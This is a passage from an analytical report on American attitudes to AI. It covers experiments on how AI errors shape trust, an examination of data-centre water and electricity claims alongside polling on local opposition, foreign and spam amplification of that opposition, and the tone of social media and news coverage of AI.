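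Each participant then saw one success or failure and estimated the chances of success on another problem. Estimates for ChatGPT fell further after a mistake on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem. By my reading of the regression's scale, the extra fall was about 5 percentage points for ChatGPT and about 11 for a human, comparing problems that 9% and 77% of people get wrong. People therefore weren't harsher on ChatGPT than on a person. They applied the same kind of rule to both, but more weakly to ChatGPT, for which the rule was wrong.

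Successes had a larger effect. Solving a hard problem raised people's estimates of ChatGPT by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. Projection can therefore make people too confident as well as too pessimistic. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose between a human and an AI for two kinds of problem, one that humans did better and one that the AI did better. After 60 choices with feedback, 34% of those who dealt with a chatty, named AI chose it for both kinds, compared with 15% of those who dealt with the same AI presented as a "black box".

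The most realistic test used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dreyfuss and Raux paired its real mistakes so that parents had rated both answers equally useless, but one was a more understandable misreading of the question. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or advice on baby food. About 900 current or expecting parents saw either the understandable mistakes or the strange ones. Trust fell 75% more among those who saw the strange ones, and 39% of them then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group.

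Dreyfuss and Raux also found that 1.3% of one group and 3.3% of the other went on to use Dewey. Those percentages are only about 6 and 15 people, so the evidence for an effect on actual use is much weaker than the evidence for an effect on trust.

The AI failures that spread online are mostly absurd ones, which are the kind people count most heavily against AI. In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggested that developers training a model could weight each mistake by how much it damages trust, as well as reducing the total number. That would make a chatbot's failures less embarrassing, but users have a harder time noticing a mistake that looks reasonable.

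### An experiment in which easy mistakes hardly mattered

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to confirm that mistakes on easy tasks do more harm than mistakes on hard ones, but their results did not confirm this. They showed each of 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five were failures. Half of the participants saw failures on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw them on the most complicated.

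The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents for each diagram it got right. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them, so the bids measure confidence better than survey answers do.

The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen easy failures bid $0.23, and those who had seen hard failures bid $0.25. Anthis and colleagues estimated this difference at about one cent, which could easily be due to chance.

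A tool that works nine times in ten is worth 45 cents a try, and one that works half the time is worth 25 cents, yet the bids fell by only 6 cents. Low bids make sense because participants had to write their own descriptions, which takes effort and may go wrong, but the bids responded surprisingly little to the error rate. Even five failures in ten reduced confidence much less than the forecasting experiments might suggest.

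The experiment rules out a large penalty for easy mistakes but not a small one. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be about 3 cents, the same as the effect of two additional failures. Easy mistakes also lowered participants' survey ratings of how useful AI is slightly more than hard mistakes did. This fits with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that the clearest effects were on people's beliefs.

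Anthis and colleagues suggest that a tool's strangeness matters less when its pattern of mistakes is clear. Calculators far outperform humans at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but people rely on them because they know what calculators can do. Participants in the diagram experiment saw ten attempts and a summary of the results, with all the failures at one end of the difficulty range. Someone who sees a screenshot of one silly answer can't see such a pattern, so the experiment may understate the effect of a viral failure.

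Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures did bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers found this by searching through their data afterwards, so another experiment should confirm it before anyone relies on it. If it holds, first impressions matter more for people who know little about AI than for people who follow the subject.

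### From one task to the next

The same chatbot can correct grammar, plan holidays and answer questions about photographs, and it may be good at one and poor at another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) had 240 people do all three tasks, in random order, with a simulated assistant whose accuracy was set at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel planning and 90% for photographs. Before each of the ten questions in a task, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI do it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next question right.

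Participants carried some of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the grammar task thinking the AI was right 40% of the time would rate it 12 to 16 points lower at the start of the travel task than someone who finished at 80%.

Biswas and colleagues call this irrational, because a perfectly rational user would start afresh with an unrelated task. That standard is too strict, because a participant couldn't know that the researchers had set the three accuracies independently, and a real chatbot that is bad at grammar may well be bad at other things. Giving the earlier task about a third of its full weight seems reasonable.

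They also measured how far people moved after each answer. Under a standard rule for rational updating, the estimate should change by

(result − previous estimate) / (n + t)

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n measures how firmly the person held their initial opinion, and t is the number of answers seen so far. Take someone who starts at 80%, with an opinion as firm as nine earlier observations (n = 9). After one wrong answer the estimate should fall by 0.8 / 10, or 8 points, to 72%. Participants moved about half as far as the rule requires, which would leave this person at about 76%.

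People who watch the same assistant answer one question after another underreact to each mistake. This seems to conflict with the public giving up on AI after one failure, but watching an assistant answer ten questions, with feedback each time, is very different from reading a vivid story about a family that lost its benefits.

Other researchers have studied spillover between different systems. Biswas and colleagues describe a "one bad apple" study by Richardson and colleagues, in which using one poorly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. They also describe a study by Manoli and colleagues, in which distrust of one AI that acted harmfully spread to AI systems in general, more than distrust of one person spread to people in general. Manoli's study comes closest to testing opinion of AI as a whole, which is what the national polls measure. Longoni's participants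 judged only a second algorithm in much the same job, minutes after reading about the first.

### When generalising is sound

A failure in one product is good evidence about another if both share the part that failed. Suppose 10% of AI products have a certain serious flaw, and journalists find it in product A. Let s be the chance that the flaw lies in something that A and B share. If it does, B has the flaw too. If it doesn't, B has the usual 10% chance. The probability that B has the flaw is then

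s + (1 − s) × 0.10

The table applies this to three invented cases.

| How A and B are related | s | Chance that B has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Two apps that run on the same model | 0.8 | 82% |
| Different models, trained in similar ways | 0.2 | 28% |
| Unrelated systems | 0 | 10% |

Many chatbots and writing tools run on models from a handful of companies, so a user who finds that one of them invents legal cases is right to be suspicious of the others. Separate systems can also share a weakness. Any system that summarises web pages could mistake a joke for advice, as Google's did when it suggested putting glue on pizza. A hospital program that reads X-rays doesn't use web pages, so that mistake is no reason to distrust it.

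Longoni and colleagues think the benefit systems in their transference experiments are unlikely to be similar, because American agencies either build their own or hire various contractors. But participants did not know this unless someone told them, and two states could have bought the same software. So the experiments show that people generalise more about algorithms than about people, but they don't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that people generalise too much. To test that, researchers would need a case where it is known how far people should generalise, such as two products with documented origins.

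A failure seen on social media is also weaker evidence about a chatbot than one a person experiences directly. Suppose one chatbot gives an absurd answer once in 10,000 questions and another once in a million. If you use one without knowing which it is and your first question gets an absurd answer, you are 100 times as likely to be using the worse one. But after a billion questions each, the worse chatbot has given about 100,000 absurd answers and the better one about 1,000. Both are practically certain to have produced a viral screenshot by then, so seeing one does little to help you tell them apart.

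### Less outrage, more doubt

People can expect an algorithm to fail again without being angry with it. In eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*). They argue that this is because people don't believe a machine has prejudiced motives. Longoni and colleagues review other experiments in which people responded less negatively to a brand when an algorithm, rather than an employee, caused harm, and were more forgiving when a self-driving car hit a pedestrian than when a human driver did.

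These results are compatible with transference, because blame and prediction are different judgements. A manager who rejects women out of prejudice deserves blame, whereas an algorithm that does the same has no motive to condemn. But people may reasonably expect the algorithm and similar software to keep rejecting women, while the next manager may be fair.

The finding about motives is not settled. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,252 people attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same discriminatory act. Bigman worked on both projects. The later one is a conference poster with few published details, so it is hard to say why the result reversed. Some participants may have pictured a neutral calculation, and others a program that had absorbed the prejudices of its makers.

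## Are the data-centre stories accurate, and who spreads them?

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in February and March, and 61% in June and July. This was the biggest change on any AI question the center asked that year. Opinion of AI as a whole hardly moved, though it would presumably have fallen too if chatbots' mistakes had caused the rise in opposition.

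Opponents of data centres mostly talk about water, electricity bills, pollution and noise. Utilities and engineers measure these things, so the stories can be checked. The answer often differs between one town and the whole country.

### A bottle of water for every question?

The best-known claim is that a chatbot uses a bottle of water to answer one question. It grew out of *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which estimated the water use of GPT-3, the language model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT. The version posted in April 2023 estimated one 500 ml bottle for a conversation of 20 to 50 questions and answers. A later revision estimated one bottle for 10 to 50 answers of 150 to 300 words each.

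The estimate covers water that evaporates in two places. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water on site, and power stations evaporate water while they generate the servers' electricity. The water behind one answer is

e × (a + P × b)

where e is the electricity the server uses, a is the water that evaporates on site per unit of that electricity, b is the water that evaporates at power stations per unit they supply, and P is the data centre's total electricity use divided by its computers' use. For the average Microsoft data centre in the United States, Li and colleagues used 0.004 kilowatt-hours for e, 0.55 litres for a, 3.14 litres for b and 1.17 for P. The result is 16.9 ml, or about 30 answers to a bottle. Power stations account for 87% of it.

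Water use per answer depends heavily on location. A bottle of water covers 70 answers in Ireland but fewer than 11 in Washington State. Washington gets most of its electricity from dams, and the method counts the extra water that evaporates from their reservoirs.

The weakest number is e, the electricity used per answer, which rests on OpenAI's 2020 statement that GPT-3 needs about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to write 100 pages. Li and colleagues considered this a cautiously low estimate, because a model of similar size used four times as much electricity per answer in later tests.

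People dropped the claim's qualifications as they repeated it. In September 2024 *The Washington Post* worked with Shaolei Ren, one of the four researchers, on a new estimate that GPT-4 used 519 ml of water, about a bottle, to write one 100-word email. That estimate assumed 35 times as much electricity as the original paper did. Short videos and posts often state that every question uses a bottle, without giving the model or date.

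Academic papers drop details too. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) applies the 10-to-50 figure to AI responses in general, although Li and colleagues estimated it for one model from 2020. It also gives AI's water footprint in 2027 as 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres. In Li and colleagues' paper, that range is for withdrawal, meaning all the water that power stations and data centres take in. Power stations return about 93% of theirs. Li and colleagues estimated that 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres would evaporate, about one-eleventh of the amount withdrawn.

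Google later published measurements from its own servers. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 ml of water in May 2025. At that rate, a 500 ml bottle covers about 1,900 prompts. But *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out that the 0.26 ml excludes the water used by power stations, which makes up most of the earlier estimate. Adding that water at the US average brings the total to about 1 ml per prompt, or 500 prompts to a bottle.

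| Estimate | Electricity per answer, with cooling (Wh) | Water on site (ml) | Water at power stations (ml) | Total (ml) | Answers per bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, US average (Li and colleagues) | 4.7 | 2.2 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 30 |
| GPT-3, Washington State (Li and colleagues) | 4.6 | 3.8 | 43.7 | 47.5 | 11 |
| Gemini, May 2025 (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.26 | not counted | 0.26 | 1,900 |
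| Gemini, May 2025, with power stations added | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 500 |
| Gemini, May 2024, inferred | 7.9 | 8.6 | 25 | 33 | 15 |

The last row is calculated from another Google figure. Elsworth and colleagues report that the electricity used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because the models became more efficient. The median prompt in May 2024 must therefore have used about 7.9 watt-hours, more than Li and colleagues had assumed for GPT-3. If each unit of electricity needed as much water then as in 2025, a bottle covered about 15 prompts. "A bottle for some tens of answers" was a fair estimate in 2024, but a year later it overstated the water used by a short text prompt by a factor of about 30.

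Google benefits from reporting a low figure, and it chose what to measure. Its median describes a typical short exchange, while long documents, videos and agents that work for hours use far more. The figure also leaves out training. The French company Mistral used a different method in its life-cycle assessment and reported 45 ml of water for an answer of about 300 words, so estimates of water per answer still differ widely.

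Even so, one person's questions use very little water. An average American uses about 300 litres a day at home, and 100 prompts a day at 1 ml each would add 0.03% to that. A billion prompts would evaporate about 69,000 gallons at Google's data centres, spread over many sites. One large data centre that cools its servers by evaporation can need over a million gallons on a hot day. Giving up chatbots therefore saves almost no water, but a town can't conclude from this that a data centre will use little.

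### Wells and water supply

More Perfect Union, a pro-labour video outlet founded by a former campaign manager for Senator Bernie Sanders, has more than 2 million subscribers and has made many videos about data centres. The blogger Andy Masley, in *More Perfect Union videos are wildly deceptive on data center water use*, argues that the videos falsely suggest that working data centres use so much water that their neighbours go short. He says they mostly do this by showing residents who describe such shortages in distant places, without correcting them. Some of the videos also show activists quoting earlier More Perfect Union videos at local government meetings.

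The most prominent case is Meta's data centre in Newton County, Georgia, where neighbours' wells dried up. Masley accepts that Meta wronged these people, but he attributes the damage to sediment from construction, before the data centre opened in 2021, and says the centre draws no groundwater. The cause matters to other towns because limits on cooling water would not prevent damage from construction. That calls for rules on digging and drainage, which would apply equally to a warehouse.

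Masley's other figures for Newton County make Meta look like an ordinary industrial customer. Its data centres use about 2% of the county's water, and a pharmaceutical factory uses about 4%. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google uses 29% of the city's water, which Masley says is the highest share anywhere. The town needed to replace a 75-year-old treatment plant. Water bills rose 7.3%, and officials estimated that they would have risen 23% without Google's tax payments.

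Masley's general claim is stronger than his evidence. He writes that data centres' operations have raised water costs nowhere, but he concedes that Meta's expansion contributed to the spending behind higher bills in Newton County, where the average monthly bill rose from about $73 in 2022 to $85 in 2025. TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026) also mentions reports from Georgia that link a data centre's operation to low water pressure, which is a different problem from sediment in a well. If those reports are right, Masley's "nowhere" is wrong for supply as well as for cost.

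Annual totals can also hide the main problem, demand on the hottest days. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026), again including Ren, estimate that data centres could take 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that American public systems withdraw in 2030. Their share of the water those systems lose to evaporation would be larger, at 4% to 7%, because data centres evaporate about 75% of what they withdraw, compared with about 12% for other customers.

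Neither figure measures the strain on one town. A public water system must be able to meet demand on the peak day of the year, when data centres need far more water than on an average day. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives the example of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin. It would use about 8 million gallons a year, which sounds small for a large industrial site and averages 23,000 gallons a day. But it asked for up to 700,000 gallons on a peak day, 30 times that average. Homes and offices typically need only 1.5 to 2.5 times their average on a peak day.

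Many towns have little spare water capacity. In the most recent national survey, from 2006, the average community water system could treat 0.72 million gallons a day more than it needed at peak demand. A data centre with 100 megawatts of computers, modest by current standards, can need 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day if it relies on evaporative cooling. In Newton County, the developer of a newly proposed data centre asked for 6 million gallons a day, which could have used up the county's surplus, and an official at the water authority told reporters "we just don't have the water". Masley's figures for tax paid per gallon imply that Meta's data centre there uses very roughly half a million gallons a day. His 2% figure is for Meta's data centre and the official was talking about the proposed one, so both can be right.

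Residents don't always pay when a data centre strains the local water system. In Wisconsin, a request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to upgrades that cost the developer over $100 million. A technology company has promised up to $400 million for water systems near its new data centres in Louisiana. Whether residents pay depends on the contract, and a town with a small budget and one lawyer may negotiate worse terms than a city would.

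Data centres can also avoid evaporation by cooling with air, but this uses more electricity. Companies report that water cooling cuts a data centre's electricity use by 25% to 35%, and saves the most in summer, when electricity demand is highest. A town that bans evaporative cooling therefore protects its own reservoir but adds to the load on the regional grid.

Water is also scarcer in some regions than in others. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* reports that the West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but account for about 70% of the industry's water use once researchers weight each gallon by local scarcity. But Masley calculates that even in Arizona, golf courses use 50 times as much water as all the state's data centres.

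### Electricity bills, noise and jobs

The complaint about electricity has better evidence behind it than the other common complaints. According to Caltech's centre for science and policy, data-centre operators call worries about water overblown but admit that worries about electricity are justified. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Han and colleagues cite a forecast of 6.7% to 12% for 2028.

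A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills in two ways. It may need new substations and power lines, and the utility may divide their cost among all its customers. It can also make electricity scarcer, which raises the price for everyone. TechSpot reports that residents and businesses have often shared the cost of such upgrades in the area run by PJM, a grid operator that covers 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. In 2025 PJM's independent market monitor estimated that demand from data centres, much of it forecast, had added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving power plants for one year. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

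Large customers can also lower other customers' bills, because they help pay for existing power lines and plants. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. Most of the very large AI sites opened after that period. A new data centre may make electricity cheaper for its neighbours if the grid has spare capacity, but probably makes it more expensive if the grid is full.

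TechSpot also reports that some customers' bills rose by as much as 76%. That increase may also reflect fuel prices, cold weather and the cost of old equipment, so it is a poor guide to how much a new data centre will raise bills. The rules about who pays affect household bills at least as much as the amount of electricity data centres use. Oregon passed a law that makes facilities using 20 megawatts or more cover their share of grid costs, and the state's largest utility then raised its rates for data centres by 30% and cut those for homes by 1.3%.

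Complaints about noise are easier to check, because an inspector can measure it at the site boundary. Neighbours of one Michigan data centre compared its constant sound to a vacuum cleaner running in the living room. The operator was fined for breaking the local noise limit and offered to buy nearby homes. Sites that generate their own power can also pollute the air. TechSpot reports that a gas-fired plant planned for an Amazon-related site in Texas has a permit to emit up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year.

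The main argument for data centres is that they create jobs, but that argument is weak once construction ends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needed about 1,500 construction workers but would have only around 100 permanent staff. Data centres create few permanent jobs for their size, but they rarely destroy jobs nearby, so some opponents exaggerate when they call them bad for local employment. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who call data centres mostly bad for local jobs rose from 15% in January to 24% in August.

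Taxes are a better argument for data centres. Google's data centres pay more than 15% of the tax revenue in the county around The Dalles, by Masley's figures. The benefit may be much smaller elsewhere, since many states exempt servers from sales tax to attract the companies.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argues mainly that data centres raise residents' bills, use their water and pollute their air while employing few people and sending the profits elsewhere. Correcting the bottle claim does not answer this argument, because a town may reasonably refuse a building that uses little water if it offers little in return. Masley's tax figures are a better reply, at least for towns that collect the tax.

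### How many people object, and why

In March 2026, 65% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 24% supported one. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed one in their area that month, 48% strongly. Annenberg found only 49% opposed at about the same time, but its respondents could say that they neither supported nor opposed one. The last column of the table leaves out everyone who didn't take a side.

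| Poll, 2026 | Oppose (%) | Support (%) | Neither or no answer (%) | Opposed among those who took a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 49 | 21 | 30 | 70 |
| Gallup, 2–18 March | 71 | about 25 | about 4 | about 74 |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 65 | 24 | 11 | 73 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61 | 14 | 25 | 81 |

The three spring polls agree closely on this measure, and Annenberg's summer figure is clearly higher. In August, about three-quarters of the 2,045 registered voters in a Heatmap Pro poll opposed a data centre near their home, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Pew's summer finding that six in ten would be uncomfortable with one nearby. In October,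 about two-thirds told ABC News and its partners that they opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and more objected to one in their own community.

FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* compares several pollsters' wordings and finds that support falls as the data centre in the question gets closer to home. Voters' support for building data centres across the country has also fallen, from 65% in March 2025 to 45% in December and about 36% in April 2026, according to Change Research (2026), a firm that polls mainly for Democratic campaigns.

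Most opponents of data centres agree that water use is a problem when an interviewer suggests it, but fewer than one in five bring it up themselves. When Quinnipiac read opponents a list of three possible reasons for their opposition, 72% agreed with electricity costs, 64% with water use and 41% with noise. Gallup let opponents answer in their own words in an April web survey, and only 18% mentioned water. The same share mentioned energy, 16% mentioned pollution, and about 20% mentioned the quality of local life, such as traffic or the loss of land. About as many named economic costs, including higher utility bills.

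Dislike of AI explains only part of this opposition. Annenberg found that 60% of heavy AI users oppose a local data centre, compared with 64% of people who never use AI, although the two groups differ widely on whether AI will harm the country. Change Research randomly varied whether its question mentioned AI, and support was only slightly lower when it did.

Americans seem to judge data centres much as they judge other industry. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, from Harvard's Salata Institute, describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 people that compared a data centre with a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a warehouse. Expectations about the quality of local life predicted people's views better than expectations about electricity prices. But opposition to data centres is unusually high for an industrial building. In Gallup's March survey, 71% opposed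 a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant.

Gallup found that opposition to data centres is lower in the dry West (63%) than in the South (75%) or Midwest (76%), which suggests that scarce water is not the main cause. Radde (2026) reports in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* that most of more than 1,500 planned data centres will go to rural places, particularly in the South and Midwest. Among existing data centres, 87% are in urban areas, according to Hatfield (2026) in *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*. Much of the opposition may therefore come from people who expect a data centre nearby but have never lived near one.

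CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few Americans claim to know a lot about data centres, so most depend on what they hear from elsewhere. In a review of the polls summarised by TechSpot, Masley concluded that people object mainly to specific local harms, but added that news coverage often describes one troubled site without comparing it with others. Readers then expect the same trouble where they live.

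Public opposition has stalled or blocked data-centre projects worth more than $100 billion, according to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). Near Tucson, Arizona, Amazon withdrew from a development called Project Blue after residents objected to its water use, Caltech reports, and similar concerns ended Project Flo in Indiana. NationofChange counts more than 530 counties and towns that have restricted or banned data centres. Hatfield reports that voters in at least 38 places chose to limit or ban them in the November 2026 elections.

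### Is the opposition manufactured?

Some people who are losing these fights blame foreign governments. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, is behind a $70 billion data-centre project in Utah that met strong local opposition. In May 2026 he said a team of data scientists had traced false attacks on the project. When an interviewer asked whether he was suggesting that his opponents took money from the Chinese Communist Party, he called it "an irrefutable fact".

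Foreign governments do spread stories against American data centres. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) describes campaigns by Russia, China and, to a lesser extent, Iran between January and June 2026. Alethea sells companies monitoring of such threats, so it gains when companies worry about them. But it says foreigners added to an existing grievance and did not start the movement against data centres.

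The largest number in the report is about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media over six months, or roughly four a day. Many of these articles look like ordinary negative news, such as an English-language article in Chinese state media about rising American electricity bills. Alethea gives no audience figures for them.

Alethea's evidence of covert work is thinner, at least for the United States. Storm-1516, a Russian operation, targeted a data centre in Armenia with invented stories, including one about an impending earthquake, on sites that imitated the technology magazines TechCrunch and Gizmodo. Rybar, a pro-Kremlin channel on the messaging service Telegram, did post about American data centres. Alethea also describes Chinese-operated accounts that used ChatGPT to draw a comic strip blaming data centres for electricity bills, in the style of a Maryland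 news outlet, and spread it on X.

TechSpot also reports that X accused China of using hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears about data centres that many Americans already share. Elon Musk, who controls X, builds large AI data centres, so he has a reason to publicise such accounts. But X's claim is only about amplification, and is weaker than O'Leary's.

Some of the fake content appears to be made for money rather than for governments. 404 Media, a technology news site owned by its journalists, found hundreds of Facebook pages with names such as "Life in Texas" that post AI-generated pictures opposing data centres. One common image shows a field where a farmer has supposedly mowed a protest message, with a version for each state. Many of the images had thousands of likes and hundreds of shares. 404 Media could not identify the pages' operators but concluded that they wanted money from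 advertising and links. Alethea traced similar groups, including "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana", to Bangladesh.

| Source | Its interest | What it counted | Its claim about the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alethea | Sells threat monitoring to companies | About 700 mentions in state media; no audience figure | Foreign states amplified it and did not create it |
| X, as TechSpot reports | Its owner builds data centres | Hundreds of bot accounts | China amplified fears that Americans already had |
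| 404 Media | Depends on readers, many of them critical of AI | Hundreds of pages, with thousands of likes on many images | Spammers are profiting from real anger |
| Kevin O'Leary | Wants to build in Utah | An analysis of posts against his project | China pays for the campaign against him |

The timing also counts against the idea that foreign campaigns created the opposition. In Change Research's polls, support for building data centres fell 20 points between March and December 2025 and 9 more by April 2026, so more than two-thirds of the fall happened before the months that Alethea studied. Foreign accounts may have been active earlier, but nobody has shown that they reached many Americans.

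A rough calculation suggests that the 700 state-media pieces explain little of the rise in opposition to local data centres. Annenberg measured a 12-point rise, which means that about 30 million more adults were opposed. If each piece had reached 10,000 different Americans and persuaded one in 20 of them, together they would have changed 350,000 minds, about 1% of that total. These assumptions are invented and probably generous. Covert posts would add to the number, as would any American outlet that repeated a foreign story without knowing its origin.

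The Facebook pages are better evidence of what people already think than of who persuaded them. Spammers post for money and copy whatever gets clicks, as they did with AI-generated pictures of Jesus made of shrimps. Michael Whitesides of Local Progress, a non-profit that works with local officials, told 404 Media that the spammers' choice of subject shows how widespread the opposition is. His organisation has an interest in that reading, though the polls support it. The pages can still strengthen the opposition, because someone who sees the same protest in many places may take it for many separate protests.

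Some Facebook pages also distort true stories. Delsia Bare and her mother, who farm in Kentucky, refused $26 million from a data-centre developer. A page for University of Alabama football fans moved the farm to Alabama and added an AI-generated picture of a woman in a field beside the Alabama flag. When 404 Media found the post, it had 56 likes and 5 shares, and one commenter had asked whether this had actually happened in Kentucky.

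## Is social media mostly negative about AI, and does it move opinion?

*Memes > Doom*, a 2026 study by the political economist Andy Hall and his group, found that videos embracing AI outnumber videos attacking it by about three to one on TikTok and YouTube. This is evidence against the idea that Americans dislike AI because their feeds are full of complaints about it, but it doesn't settle the matter, since a few angry videos may change more minds than many silly ones. Researchers also need to know whether seeing such videos changes anyone's opinion.

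### What 25,000 videos were about

Hall's group searched both platforms for videos from 2026 that matched keywords linked to positive or negative views of AI. They collected about 25,000 videos with more than 2 billion total views. Software transcribed the speech, and two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, filtered the videos for relevance and stance, checked them again under stricter rules and assigned each a subject from a fixed list. The researchers adjusted this process using videos they had checked by hand, and they watched many others.

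After watching the videos, the researchers called the two groups "adopters" and "resisters" instead of "positive" and "negative", because most people who post AI videos are using the technology without making a case for it. The table breaks down each group's views by subject. The subjects listed cover 96% of the adopters' views and 81% of the resisters'.

| Adopting videos | Share of views (%) | Resisting videos | Share of views (%) |
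|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | 43 | Creative theft | 22 |
| Careers and productivity | 25 | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19 |
| Creative tools | 15 | Job losses | 13 |
| Education | 8 | General hatred of AI | 13 |
| AI companions | 4 | Threats to human existence | 8 |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1 | Energy and data centres | 6 |

A typical adopting video shows an AI-generated panda dancing, or someone explaining how ChatGPT helped them plan a way out of debt. Resisting videos are angrier, and on TikTok their creators are better organised. Artists who accuse AI companies of theft share hashtags such as #noAI, encourage people to pay human artists, and coordinate requests to take down AI-generated work. Videos about lost jobs are often personal, with creators blaming particular people, such as Mark Zuckerberg. On TikTok, these videos are often about manual and service jobs rather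 than the office jobs that AI companies warn about.

These subjects differ from the worries that dominate polls. Most Americans expect AI to reduce jobs and oppose a data centre nearby, but job losses account for only 13% of the resisters' views and data centres for 6%. With three adopting videos for every resisting one, videos against data centres would make up roughly 1.5% of the total. TikTok and YouTube are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the 12-point rise in opposition to local data centres that Annenberg recorded in 2026. Local news, public meetings and Facebook, none of which the study covers, are more likely causes.

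### How far to trust the ratio

Hall's group classified what creators did with AI, not how viewers reacted. One reader of the study commented that a video with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints about slop counts the same as one that people loved. Feeds also play videos that users didn't choose, and a person who scrolls past in irritation may still add to the view count.

The search terms affect the ratio too. Suppose a platform returns up to 500 videos per search, and researchers use 30 terms that enthusiasts favour and 10 that critics favour. They could collect 15,000 and 5,000 videos, a ratio of three to one, even if the two camps had posted equally often. These numbers are invented, but any sample built from keyword searches has this problem. Such samples also miss videos that don't contain the search terms, such as a clip of a chatbot's embarrassing mistake with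 a caption that never mentions AI.

Memes are the hardest to interpret. They make up 43% of the adopters' views, and if they make up the same share of their videos, leaving them out would cut the ratio from 3 to about 1.7. Someone who posts an AI meme, such as a dancing panda, has certainly adopted AI, but people who have to scroll past it may conclude only that AI fills the internet with junk.

A few very popular videos can also distort shares based on views. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) mentions an AI-generated video about a poor cat whose partner leaves him for a rich one. It had 186.5 million views, which would be 9% of all the views in Hall's sample.

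Individual feeds can also differ from the overall ratio, because ranking systems favour posts that resemble what a person has already watched. For example, the overall ratio would still be three to one if three-quarters of users saw only adopting videos and the other quarter saw only resisting ones.

Adopting videos still lead when memes are excluded, so the data from these two platforms don't support the claim that social media is mostly negative about AI. The study leaves out X, Facebook and Reddit, and because it covers only 2026, it can't show whether videos became more hostile as opinion soured. Its list of subjects doesn't include AI mistakes, so a funny chatbot error may be counted as a meme, and the study can't show how often people come across AI failures.

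### Is news coverage more negative?

Newspapers are easier to sample than social media feeds, and researchers know more about them. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles that mentioned AI only in passing, or that their search had caught by accident through names such as Air India. Two language models then rated each article's tone and described its moral, meaning the lesson a reader would probably take from it.

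An estimated 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of North American articles on other topics. In the other regions, about 13% to 15% of AI articles and 15% to 25% of other articles were negative.

North American articles were also more likely to carry a cautionary moral, such as a warning about risk or greed. The gap with the other regions was 15.1 percentage points, but it shrank to 5.0 once Piper and Pearman accounted for tone. About two-thirds of the gap therefore reflects a general habit of negative reporting, and the remaining third may be specific to AI.

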